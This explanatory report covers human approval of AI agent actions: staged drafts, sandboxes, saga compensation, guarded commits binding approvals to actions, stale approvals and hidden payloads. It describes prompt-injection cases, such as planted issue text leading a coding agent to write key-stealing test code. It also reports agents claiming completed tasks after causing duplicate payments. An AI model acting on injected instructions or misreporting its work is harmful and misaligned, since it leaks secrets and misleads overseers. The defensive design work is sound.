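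Multi-signature approval strictly controls who signs, but it doesn't help the signers judge what they are signing. Someone approving a bank payment usually sees the supplier's name, while a key holder may see only the recipient's address as a long string of characters, or encoded instructions to a program on the network. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because nobody can order the network to return the money.

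### How often workflows include a human step

Many firms connect language models to their other software through general workflow tools. In n8n, for example, users build a process from linked steps called nodes. One node might collect new emails, another pass them to a model, and a third post the model's summary to a chat channel. Users of these tools don't have to include an approval step.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 publicly shared n8n workflows that use language models. Only 167 (2.78%) had a detectable human step between a model and an external action. In 1,592 workflows (26.5%), the model's output could reach an outside service with no check in between. In another 2,509 (41.8%), it first passed through automated logic, such as a filter or a format test. Most of the rest had no path from a model to an external action,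 and the researchers could not trace the others. Excluding both of these groups, 3.9% of workflows had a human step.

The researchers analyzed the files that define the workflows without running them. Their software started at each model and followed the connections for up to six steps, looking for nodes that act on outside services and for human approval along the way. It counted signs of approval such as a dedicated approval node or the phrase "wait for approval", but not a word such as "review" in a node's name, which might only describe the task. The researchers inspected 200 workflows by hand and found that the software had traced their paths correctly.

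The 2.78% could be too high or too low as a measure of human control. A workflow counted as human-controlled if any of its paths included an approval, even if the model could act freely along another. But the method probably misses the most familiar kind of staging. One n8n workflow that Tang and colleagues describe sorts incoming Gmail messages and saves the model's replies as drafts. A person has to send those drafts, but the workflow contains no approval node, so the software would probably class it as automated.

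Public templates also differ from the workflows that firms use. Many are tutorials or demonstrations, and a firm might well add an approval step before using one with its customers. The study is good evidence that people who publish n8n templates rarely build in human approval, but much weaker evidence of how often firms' agents act without review.

Some workflow templates do include a person. In one, a model improves a text that someone has submitted, and the workflow sends an approval request by Slack or email. It publishes the text if it is approved, follows a separate branch if it is rejected, and alerts a manager if nobody answers in time. Another template uses Claude to extract the details from scanned invoices and checks them against a database for duplicates. It sends only ambiguous cases to a person, which saves the reviewer time. However, a wrong amount that looks plausible could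 get through, because the automated checks do not compare the extracted details with the original invoice.

An approval step in n8n is also easier to remove than a bank's. The workflow holds the credentials for the services it uses, so anyone who can edit the workflow can delete the approval node and leave the rest running. The table compares this arrangement with those for email, code, purchases and payments.

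| Domain | What is staged | Who holds the power to execute | What the reviewer sees | Can the result be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | A draft message | The user, and also the agent's software if it has permission to send | The recipients, text and attachments | No; the sender can only follow up with another message |
| Code on GitHub | A pull request | People with write access, or automatic merging if someone has enabled it | The changed lines, a description and the results of checks | The code usually can, but not the effects it has already had on users or data |
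| Purchase confirmed by the buyer (AP2 or ACP) | A checkout with final details | The buyer, who signs or authorizes it | The items, total price and payment method | Often, through cancellation, return or refund |
| Purchase authorized in advance (AP2) | A set of conditions; the order comes later | The agent, within those conditions | The conditions, but not the final order | Often, through cancellation, return or refund |
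| Bank payment with dual approval | A payment instruction | An approver other than the preparer | The payee, account number, amount and date | Sometimes, if the bank can stop or recall it |
| Cryptocurrency with multi-signature approval | A proposed transaction | Any *m* of the *n* key holders together | An address and amount, or encoded instructions | No, unless the recipient sends the money back |
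| General workflow tool | Whatever reaches an approval step, if there is one | The workflow, using its stored credentials | Whatever its author chose to include in the request | Depends on the service it acts on |

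## What can happen before the human commits?

A reviewer who rejects a staged action prevents its intended effect, but the agent has already taken other actions to prepare it. Suppose a supplier emails the software firm a link to a revised contract. The agent opens the link, searches the web for news about the supplier and saves a draft reply. If the owner deletes the draft, the supplier's server still has a record of the visit, and the search company still has the query.

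### Four kinds of early effect

Visiting the supplier's website discloses information. If the link contains a code unique to that email, the supplier learns that someone at the firm has opened the message, and when. A read receipt reveals the same thing. Search terms can reveal more, for example if the agent searches for the supplier's name together with "insolvency". An attacker can also use a prompt injection to make the agent copy private data into a web address, so that fetching the page sends the data out.

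Coding agents usually execute code before anyone reviews it. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), Copilot automatically runs a project's tests and its linter, a program that looks for likely errors and bad style. Copilot tries to fix any problems before asking for a review, so the code may have run several times by then.

An agent can also reserve something that other people could have used. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car. While the agent holds the room, the hotel can't sell it to anyone else. Similarly, when a bank authorizes a card purchase, it sets aside the price, and the customer can't spend that money until the shop collects or releases it.

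Finally, other people may see unfinished work. GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* (2026) describes a button that has Copilot repair a failed automated job. Copilot uploads its fix to the user's branch, then tags the user for review, so a colleague working on the same branch could download the fix before the user has looked at it. Similarly, people who share a mailbox can see drafts that the user hasn't reviewed.

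### Workflows that run on unreviewed code

GitHub can start a workflow as soon as someone opens a pull request, so by default it asks for human approval before running one on Copilot's changes. A workflow can run Copilot's code with access that Copilot itself lacks, such as passwords or keys that GitHub stores for workflows but keeps out of Copilot's sessions.

Suppose Copilot reads an issue in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and it adds a line to one of the firm's tests. The line collects any keys it can find and sends them to the attacker. When Copilot runs the test on its own machine, the workflow's secrets aren't there, and a firewall blocks connections to unauthorized addresses. Copilot then opens a pull request. If a workflow runs the same test with a key to the firm's customer database, the attacker may get the key before anyone merges the change.

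By default, GitHub Actions workflows need approval before they run on code written by Copilot. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, GitHub's announcement of a change made in March 2026, explains that the company treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project because of the access that workflows may have. But waiting for approval delays the test results that developers need to check Copilot's work, so administrators can now let the workflows run immediately. GitHub's documentation warns that this could give unreviewed code written by Copilot access to secrets or write access to the repository.

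By default, reviewers have to decide whether the code is safe to run before the workflow's results can help them judge whether it is correct, and they have to approve again when Copilot uploads further changes. Turning the approval requirement off seems reasonable where workflows hold no secrets and can only read the repository. A firm whose workflows hold live keys could first move those keys into workflows that run only after the merge.

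GitHub has kept human approval as the default elsewhere. A June entry in GitHub's *actions Archives* (2026) announces that pull requests created by GitHub's automation bot can run workflows, but only with a user's approval. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a separate product that runs agents inside workflows, and explains that the designers wanted agents to have no access to secrets. Programs in an ordinary workflow share one machine and one level of trust, so an agent there could reach keys meant for other programs.

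### Previews that have effects

A preview shows what an action would do, but producing the preview may itself require action. For example, an engineer or an agent using Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing servers and other cloud infrastructure, describes the desired infrastructure in configuration files. The command "terraform plan" compares this description with what already exists and lists the changes needed, and "terraform apply" makes them. A plan is therefore a staged action, and a reviewer would naturally assume that nothing has happened yet.

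Terraform looks up information through data sources to make its plan accurate. According to HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data*, these can fetch information from outside services but do not create or modify resources. Terraform normally reads them before it creates the plan, so that the list of changes shows real values, according to *Data Sources*, from an older version of HashiCorp's documentation. However, according to a reply in the forum thread *Data sources forcing replacement even though nothing has changed*, Terraform waits until "apply" to read a data source if the query needs a value that does not exist yet or depends on something that the plan will change.

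Even a lookup that changes nothing discloses the query to the service that answers it. Whether a lookup changes anything depends on how its developer wrote it. A page for Terraform plugin developers, also titled *Data Sources*, describes data sources as "intended to have no side-effects", but this is an instruction that developers can break. In the forum thread *Data source side effects*, a developer had planned to store settings in memory for a later step using a data source. That effect would be harmless, but a careless or malicious developer could write a lookup that alters a database.

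One type of data source, called "external", runs a program on the computer that prepares the plan. *Terraform doesn't execute data external in plan phase* describes one that runs a Python script. In *Data external runs before resource proxmox_vm_qemu*, a user asked why one ran before Terraform had created a virtual machine, and a reply confirmed that Terraform evaluates data sources as early as possible. If an agent adds a script this way, a reviewer who runs "terraform plan" to see the consequences may execute the script. The reviewer should read the configuration first, or create the plan somewhere the script can do no damage.

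### Isolated workspaces

The usual way to contain early execution is to give the agent a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code without touching the user's own files. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cloud sandboxes for coding agents that have their own copy of the files and limits on network access and computing resources. GitHub destroys Copilot's environment when the session ends, along with any faulty package Copilot installed there.

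*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts an agent's permissions into three tiers. In the first, the agent can only read and search. In the second, it can edit files, run tests and install packages inside an isolated workspace. The third covers network access, credentials, publishing and other actions that can have effects outside that workspace. In the survey's scheme, these actions need a person's approval. This division is sensible for coding, but the first tier is only safe if the agent can't read secrets or send its search terms to an outside service.

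Resetting a sandbox takes more than restoring its files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some agent systems undo file edits but leave programs running with the old contents in memory. A server might keep using a setting that has been removed from its configuration file, which would make the next test result misleading. DeltaBox therefore saves and restores files and running programs together. *AOSpec* (2026), which speeds up agents by running likely actions in advance, uses sandboxes of this kind and does not run an action early if it can't isolate the action's effects.

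Sandboxes can also interfere with legitimate work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 41 of which involved a sandbox that was too strict or too loose. Some sandboxes blocked tests or builds, and the software then offered to rerun the command without protection. Repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off.

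### File changes held until a person accepts them

An agent that works directly on the user's computer can do damage outside its project. In 42% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues found actual harm or a demonstrated attack, the harm extended beyond the project's folder. Of the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered the data, 40% involved permanent loss. Public reports probably overrepresent dramatic failures, so these figures do not show how often agents cause harm.

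YoloFS is a file system for Linux that sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS saves the new version separately and shows the agent that version from then on. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves it on the disk. The agent can therefore build and test its work as usual. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to apply the changes to the real files, which the agent cannot do itself.

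YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, failed ten of the tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot in eight of the 11.

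Claude Code accepted the damage in the remaining three. In one, an installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and Claude judged the new contents "safe and expected". YoloFS still held the changes for the user to reject. However, a program played the user in these tests, so the results don't show how many people would have noticed the problem. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code. When the team used YoloFS to build and modify the Linux kernel, more than 100,000 files changed, far too many for anyone to inspect one by one.

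Holding changes also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file operations, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it, but needed the user's permission 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. YoloFS lets an agent edit project files freely because the user can discard the edits later. It asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file outside the project, because a rollback can't undo the read or recover contents that have reached an attacker.

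Chen and colleagues' system Cordon, which checks a whole task before releasing its effects, keeps file changes in a similar "shadow" copy. In 15 recovery trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon always restored the files well enough for the task to continue. Git's reset command never did, because it left behind new files that Git was not tracking. Deleting those files as well raised Git's successes to 12, but it still did not restore some file permissions.

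Discarding failed work can also improve the finished draft. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, adapt the four standard guarantees of database transactions, known as ACID, to agents:

- **Atomicity:** the effects of a task become visible together or not at all.
- **Consistency:** the result meets the task's requirements, even if the agent reaches it differently each time.
- **Isolation:** agents working at the same time do not corrupt each other's work.
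- **Durability:** accepted results and the evidence for them survive a crash.

One data-analysis agent keeps a step's output only if it passes automated checks. On 104 tasks it scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same language model. On one group of tasks, its score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps could affect later ones. The tests covered only data analysis, so they support discarding bad intermediate work but provide little evidence about undoing a booking or a payment.

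### Outgoing messages held until the commit

A file system can't undo a sent email, so the runtime has to hold the message before sending it. Cordon places such messages in an "outbox". Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, intercepts the call to the email tool and reports to the agent that the message is queued. The agent can continue working, and Atomix sends the message only when the whole task commits.

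Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because an earlier step had failed. With no protection, all 500 went out. A system that relied on compensating actions sent 400, and one that restored the agent's earlier state and tried again sent 200. Atomix sent none of them and delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out. Two older techniques did equally well but needed more custom code for each tool.

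This protection depends on a developer correctly marking the email tool as irreversible. When the researchers mislabeled the tool on purpose, 300 of the 500 emails went out. Even with correct labels, a task that sends two messages can fail after only the first has gone out. Atomix can then only record what happened, because the two receiving services offer no way to ensure that either both messages are accepted or neither is.

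A runtime can delay an email because the agent doesn't need a reply to finish the draft. It can't usefully delay a web search, since the agent needs the results for its next step, so the firm has to decide in advance which sites the agent may contact, or have the agent ask before sending a sensitive query.

### Compensation

Some effects have to happen before the human commits. For example, an agent may need to reserve a hotel room before offering it to the user. If the user rejects the booking, the agent can cancel the reservation. Engineers call such an offsetting action compensation.

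Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out the idea for databases in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. A saga divides a long transaction into smaller steps, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Each step that might need reversing has a compensating step, so C₁ compensates for T₁. If the saga fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

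The reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. In the holiday example, the agent would cancel the rental car and the hotel before the flight. The flight is refundable, but the hotel charges a cancellation fee, so rejecting the draft costs the user money. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that compensation is itself an operation that needs permission and can fail. For instance, the agent might have permission to book a room but not to cancel the booking.

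Agents make compensation harder because nobody knows beforehand which steps they will take. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that address this. SagaLLM uses a language model to write the compensating actions when it plans the task. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, has an "Undo Agent" that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that SagaLLM's model may choose the wrong compensating action or give it the wrong inputs. This is a serious weakness because the system needs compensation when something has already gone wrong. It would be safer for each tool's developer to specify how to reverse the tool's actions.

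*POLAR* also criticizes earlier systems for revealing the recovery steps only after the agent has acted. A reviewer could better judge a hotel booking if the draft included the cancellation terms. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the firm later discovers that a supplier's invoice was fake, it can find every payment and message that relied on the invoice.

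Combining compensation with held messages and careful retries can work fairly well. In a test on 30 simulated customer-service tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects, while most alternatives, including compensation alone, completed at most 7%. Restoring earlier states and trying again did almost as well, at 53%, but this was the method that sent 200 unwanted emails.

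### Effects that no rollback reaches

The table shows what can remain when a reviewer rejects a draft, even if the software reverses everything it can.

| Early effect | Best protection | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Restrict in advance what the agent can read and whom it can contact | Whatever the recipient has learned |
| Execution | Run code in a sandbox without secrets | Any change or message that got out of the sandbox |
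| Reservation | Check availability without placing a hold | Cancellation fees and sales lost during the hold |
| Visibility | Keep the draft in a private workspace | Notifications, and what colleagues have read or copied |

If an agent leaks a database key, the firm can replace it so the attacker can't use it again. Replacing the key is a form of compensation, but it doesn't retrieve any customer records the attacker has already copied. Checks at execution also come too late, because the leak happened during preparation. Similarly, Atomix can't hide a reservation from the hotel while the user decides, and cancelling the reservation won't bring back a guest who has booked elsewhere.

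## How is the executed action kept identical to the approved one?

Suppose the owner of the software firm approves a supplier payment at 8 a.m. and the payment goes out at 4 p.m. In between, the agent, another program or a colleague could change the amount or the account number. The approval protects the owner only if something checks that the payment sent is the one the owner saw.

Recording a click on "approve" doesn't by itself ensure that the approved action is the one executed. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify the version Alice saw, the steps that led to it or the firm's rules at the time. The software that carries out the action may also not check the decision. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran 59 public n8n workflows that ask for approval, and four of them performed the action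 after a rejection. Three of those four never tested whether the answer was yes or no. The researchers chose workflows with approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 isn't a failure rate for n8n as a whole.

Before agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually also performed it with their own login, but now a person may review the change while the agent's process holds the credential used to merge it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the action that ran could differ from the approved one in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could measure this.

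The remedy is binding, a technical link that lets only the exact action a reviewer approved be executed.

### Fingerprints

Binding usually relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two different files that share a code. Software can store the code for a payment when the owner approves it, calculate it again just before execution and compare the two.

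An action's fingerprint can change even when the difference doesn't matter. An extra space in the supplier's name alters it as thoroughly as a new account number does. Designers therefore convert each action to a standard form before computing the fingerprint, with the fields in a fixed order and the values written in a fixed way. The fingerprint also covers only the data used to compute it. If the software leaves out the account number, anyone can change that number without changing the fingerprint.

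### The guarded commit

The most detailed design for binding a human approval to an agent's action is the guarded commit, which Bindschaedler and colleagues propose for actions that the firm can't cleanly undo. It has four stages:

1. **Fix the rules.** When the task starts, a component called the transaction manager records which version of the firm's approval policy applies and which earlier decisions are on file. It also fixes the plan, which lists the steps the task may take and where a person must approve.
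2. **Save the evidence.** The policy specifies what a reviewer must see for each kind of action. The software saves exactly that material as a snapshot. For a code merge, this could include the changed lines and the test results.
3. **Record the decision.** The software writes the decision to a ledger, along with the reviewer's identity, the time and the fingerprints of the action and the evidence. The ledger is append-only, so a program can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones.
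4. **Check and execute.** A separate component, the commit adapter, compares the pending action with the record. It alone holds the credential for the action, such as the key that releases payments.

The adapter executes the action only if four conditions hold:

1. **Coverage.** The steps that led to the action include the kind of approval the plan requires. An approval on a different branch of the plan doesn't count. The runtime supplies the list of steps, because a language model might misreport them.
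2. **Same rules.** The reviewer decided under the policy version and the set of earlier decisions that the manager fixed at the start.
3. **Same content.** The fingerprint of the action matches the one in the approval record.
4. **Valid source.** If the approval comes from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, that decision or rule must properly apply to the present case, and the software must write a new record for it.

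If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action, and a person may have to review it again.

All four conditions are useless if the agent can reach the credential, because it could then pay the supplier without going through the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design assumes the credential is kept out of the agent's reach, which they call credential confinement, but doesn't provide this itself. They note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the user's own credentials are accessible.

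To confine the credential, a firm could issue the adapter a short-lived key that works for one approved action, block the agent's direct connections to the payment service, or run the agent in a sandbox from which it can only submit requests. A bank login that can create payments but not release them has much the same effect. With the credential confined, an attacker who controls the agent can stall the work but can't forge an approval. An attacker who controls the adapter or the ledger can still defeat the whole scheme.

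### One payment from draft to execution

Suppose the agent prepares a $4,800 payment to a printing company, using an account ending in 3391 as the destination. The policy requires the owner to see the invoice and the supplier's entry in the firm's records, so the software saves both. The owner remembers a $300 credit from last month and corrects the amount before approving. The ledger then holds three fingerprints, shown here with invented codes.

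| Part of the record | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Pay $4,800 to the account ending in 3391 | 5b0e… |
| Change | Reduce the amount by $300 | c27a… |
| After | Pay $4,500 to the account ending in 3391 | 91d4… |

Before writing the record, the software applies the change to the original and confirms that the result matches the final version. An auditor can later see what the agent proposed and what the owner corrected. If the agent resubmits its original $4,800 payment, the adapter refuses it.

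Now suppose that at noon someone replaces the account number with one ending in 8820. At four o'clock, the adapter calculates the altered payment's fingerprint as e63f…, which doesn't match 91d4…. It sends no money, and the owner has to review the payment again. But binding can't detect faults that were present when the owner approved, so if the wrong account number was already in the draft at 8 a.m., the fingerprints match and the payment goes through.

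Kodathala and colleagues' system, ASU, stores its own copy of the action and executes only that copy. The owner's phone signs the copy's fingerprint with a secret key that the agent can't reach, so an outsider can later verify that the phone approved that action. In 27,108 scripted trials, ASU stopped every attempt to substitute a different action or reuse an approval, while a version that didn't bind approvals to actions let them all through. The trials used simulated approvers, which is adequate for testing the binding but provides no evidence about how people would behave.

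An unaltered request can still do more than the owner approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* gives the example of an agent asking a database to mark an invoice as paid, which triggers an automatic rule that also creates a notification nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the changes provisionally, compares them with the approved list and cancels them all if any isn't on the list. On 12 business tasks, it rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault and let every correct run through. Payment companies and email providers don't usually let a customer's software inspect provisional changes, so there EffectMatch can only detect some mismatches afterwards and stop later steps.

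### What the tests of guarded commits cover

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the coverage check on 999 artificial plans. Some were sound, and others lacked an approval step, had the wrong kind of approval or covered only some of the branches. The checker accepted all the sound plans and rejected all the faulty ones. This is a good test of whether the checker works as designed, but the researchers wrote the plans and chose the faults themselves. A real agent might reach the payment service by a route that isn't in the plan.

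The second test used 271,035 public records of people reviewing code changes, machine translations and writing suggestions. The researchers converted the records to the ledger's format, then reconstructed the reviewed items and recalculated their fingerprints. The fingerprints matched in all 252,386 cases where the original data contained the item. A firm could therefore expect to recover the exact text or code that someone approved, although the test didn't check what appeared on the reviewer's screen.

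Nobody in these tests used a live guarded-commit system. The researchers did not test the adapter against an attacker or compare the design with an existing arrangement such as GitHub's required reviews. They also tried rules for skipping some reviews, which is separate from binding. The design covers one decision-maker per approval step, so a firm that requires two people to approve a payment would have to extend it. A valid record proves only that an authorized reviewer approved this version with this evidence on file. The tests provide no evidence that reviewers who use such a system make good decisions.

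### A legal requirement for payments

European Union law already requires a form of binding for many online payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank that must apply strong customer authentication has to ask for at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered phone. The bank must also make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the resulting authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, and the bank may accept each code only once. The regulation's term for this is dynamic linking, which Kodathala and colleagues took as the model for binding agents' actions.

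The law lets the bank choose how to achieve the required result. The regulation's introduction (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the code. The European Banking Authority (EBA) answers questions about the rules, and its *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* also leaves the method open. A bank may calculate the code from part or none of the payee's account number, as long as changing the payee still invalidates the code.

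If the owner approves all five supplier payments together, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. EBA's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* confirms that the code must be specific to every payee, and that changing, adding or deleting a single account number voids it. The regulation doesn't require the code to be specific to each amount, so under a literal reading, someone could move €500 from one supplier's payment to another's without voiding the code. A separate duty to protect the integrity of payment details should prevent this, but the owner would be safer with a system that fingerprints the whole list of payees and amounts.

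Dynamic linking leaves gaps for a firm whose agent prepares payments. It covers the amount and the payee but not the invoice number or the payment date. Banks may also skip strong authentication for some payments of up to €30, for payees on a list the customer has approved, and for dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure. A firm's regular supplier payments could easily fall under one of the last two exemptions. The rules are also due to change. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a successor regulation on October 29, but Parliament still has to vote on it.

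### Approvals that go stale

An approval can become wrong even if nobody changes the draft. If the firm blocks the printing company for suspected fraud at noon, the payment still has the fingerprint the owner approved. The guarded commit's four conditions wouldn't necessarily detect the block, because they compare the payment with the saved evidence and with the rules as they stood when the task began. EffectMatch would detect it, because it voids the approval when the underlying records change.

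Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls this a stale approval and illustrates it with a budget. A team has a daily limit of ten credits and has spent nine. While a one-credit transfer waits for a person's approval, another one-credit transfer goes through. If the reviewer then approves the first transfer and the software doesn't recheck the budget, the team will have spent eleven. The software can either recheck the budget when it commits the transfer or reserve the credit when it stages the transfer. A reservation guarantees that the approval will still be valid, but nobody else can spend that credit while the transfer awaits review.

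Some agent software does neither. Deng and colleagues had a user approve a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance. The agent framework Agno made the transfer anyway in all four test cases, with each of three language models. In a second set of cases, the user withdrew the approval and asked for a different transfer. Agno acted on the stored approval before it processed the new message, so the old transfer went through. The tests targeted suspected weak points, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

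Approvals go stale faster in some settings than in others. *Approved Too Late* (2026) rechecked an automated approver's decisions after the same delay in five test environments. The share of decisions that had changed ranged from 5.3% to 48.4%. An expiry time alone is therefore a crude safeguard, because an approval could be outdated long before it expires in one setting and still valid long after in another.

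It is better to check the facts the decision depended on. For a purchase, these include the price and whether the item is still in stock. If the price has risen, the buyer may need to decide again. For an email, the software can check whether anyone has written in the thread since the agent drafted the reply, because a customer may have answered their own question. For a pull request, it can check whether the code it will be merged into has changed since the tests ran, because two changes that each work alone can fail together. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that GitHub ties an approval to the changed lines, but not to the evidence the reviewer saw or the version of the firm's policy.

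Checks that are too broad cause needless interruptions. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested three kinds of check on 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting access. Some changes made the pending action unsafe, but 1,600 were harmless, such as an auditor adding a note to a record. A check for any change anywhere in the system blocked the action after every harmless change. A check on the version of the relevant record blocked it after 80% of them. A check on specific conditions, such as "the supplier is approved", blocked it after none of them.

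All three checks stopped every unsafe action that the listed conditions covered. In a further test of five dangers that the conditions left out, the condition check missed all five. For supplier payments, it seems sensible to check the version of the supplier's record as well as the listed conditions. Those records rarely change, and an unnecessary second look does much less harm than a payment to the wrong account.

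The runtime should keep its own record of the version number. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number that small language models wrote into their requests, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because the models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had been shown. No decisions led to an unsafe change when the runtime's own record was used.

The check and the action also have to happen as one indivisible step. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately made changes between a separate check and the action, 45.5% of decisions led to an unsafe change, the same as with no check. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a similar result from a single test. An approved file edit waited in a queue while another session saved a newer version. The software rechecked the user, the file and the permissions, but not the file's version, and overwrote the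 newer work. A database can compare and write in one step, but an email service generally can't make sending conditional on whether the thread has changed, so the software can only keep the gap short.

### Retries that must not pay twice

If the connection drops before the bank confirms the $4,500 payment, the obvious response is to check the account and resend the payment only if it isn't there. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in 25,930 runs, with nine language models using simulated services for tasks such as billing customers and sending email.

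Checking whether the action took effect before trying again works when the action has already happened and only the reply was lost. In that case, the strongest models, instructed to act exactly once, repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in transit, they found no sign of the action, sent the request again and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs.

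Li also proves that a more careful model can't solve this just by checking whether the first request took effect. If that request was lost, the agent must eventually resend it to finish the task. A delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it arrives, so the agent will resend in that case too. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, which few services do.

With an idempotency key, a request can be retried without knowing what happened to the first attempt, because the service acts only once on requests with the same key. When Li made every service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. The rest came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. Software can prevent both mistakes by generating the key itself, as the guarded commit does when it derives the key from the approval record. This is worth doing because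 an agent is unlikely to report the mistake. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

The payment company Stripe rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, which also guards against an altered payment. But Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and it then treats a request with that key as new. A payment that appears to fail on Friday evening could therefore go out twice if the software retries it on Monday. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises customers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the original request.

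A key also doesn't prevent a double payment if the agent stages the same invoice twice and the owner approves both drafts. Each approval has its own record and therefore its own key, so the bank accepts both payments as legitimate. To catch this, the firm needs a separate rule, such as refusing a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number.

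## What can a draft hide from the person who approves it?

Binding ensures that the payment the owner approved is the one that goes out, but the owner may have overlooked something harmful in it. A hidden payload is a harmful element of a staged action that the reviewer doesn't see or can't recognize from what is on the screen. An attacker may have planted it through a prompt injection, and the draft can look like any other in the queue.

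### Faults in the action and faults in its history

Suppose the owner asks the agent to reconcile the month's invoices and email only the summary totals to the firm's outside auditor. If the agent addresses the draft to a stranger, the owner can catch the mistake by reading the recipient line.

Now suppose the draft is addressed to the auditor, an approved recipient, and has an attachment with an ordinary name, report.csv. Several steps earlier, while reconciling the invoices, the agent read a supplier's note that contained an attacker's instructions, and it copied the individual invoice lines into the file. The email breaks the owner's rule only because the attachment contains those lines.

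*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to distinguish two kinds of fault. A reviewer can see a local violation, such as a wrong recipient, in the proposed action itself, but can recognize a cumulative violation only by connecting the action with earlier steps.

In this example the owner could open the file and see the invoice lines, but sometimes even a careful reading of the draft isn't enough. A sentence about a client's expansion plans reads the same whether the agent took it from a press release or from a confidential email.

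### What reviewers overlook in email, code and transactions

The screen where someone reviews an email may not show everything the recipient will get. Formatting can hide text, the email program may collapse older messages below the reply, and a link's text may not match the address it opens.

A pull request shows the changed lines, but most software also relies on dependencies, which are packages of code that other people wrote. A one-line change to a package's name or version may bring in thousands of lines that the pull request doesn't show, and the reviewer can read that one line without realizing that it matters.

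A draft command can also hide its effects. In 31 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

An encoded cryptocurrency transaction may be complete and accurate on the screen, but few signers can read it. The industry calls approving one anyway "blind signing."

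People who are busy with a task rarely notice that an agent is working against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with secretly compromised agents. In one task the agent leaked information by email, and in another it recommended a malicious code package. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, 8.6% of people who had seen only a general warning at the start had noticed the problem, compared with 25.0% of those whom an alert had interrupted when the agent's output was suspicious. None of the IT professionals noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of the other users.

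The study's participants were using an agent, not reviewing its drafts, so the study doesn't show how often a reviewer would approve a hidden payload. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable. Still, the alert helped much more when people could easily check the output. In the email task, it raised the rate only from 9.3% to 15%.

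### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The theft depended on people approving a transaction that someone had prepared for them, though no AI agent was involved.

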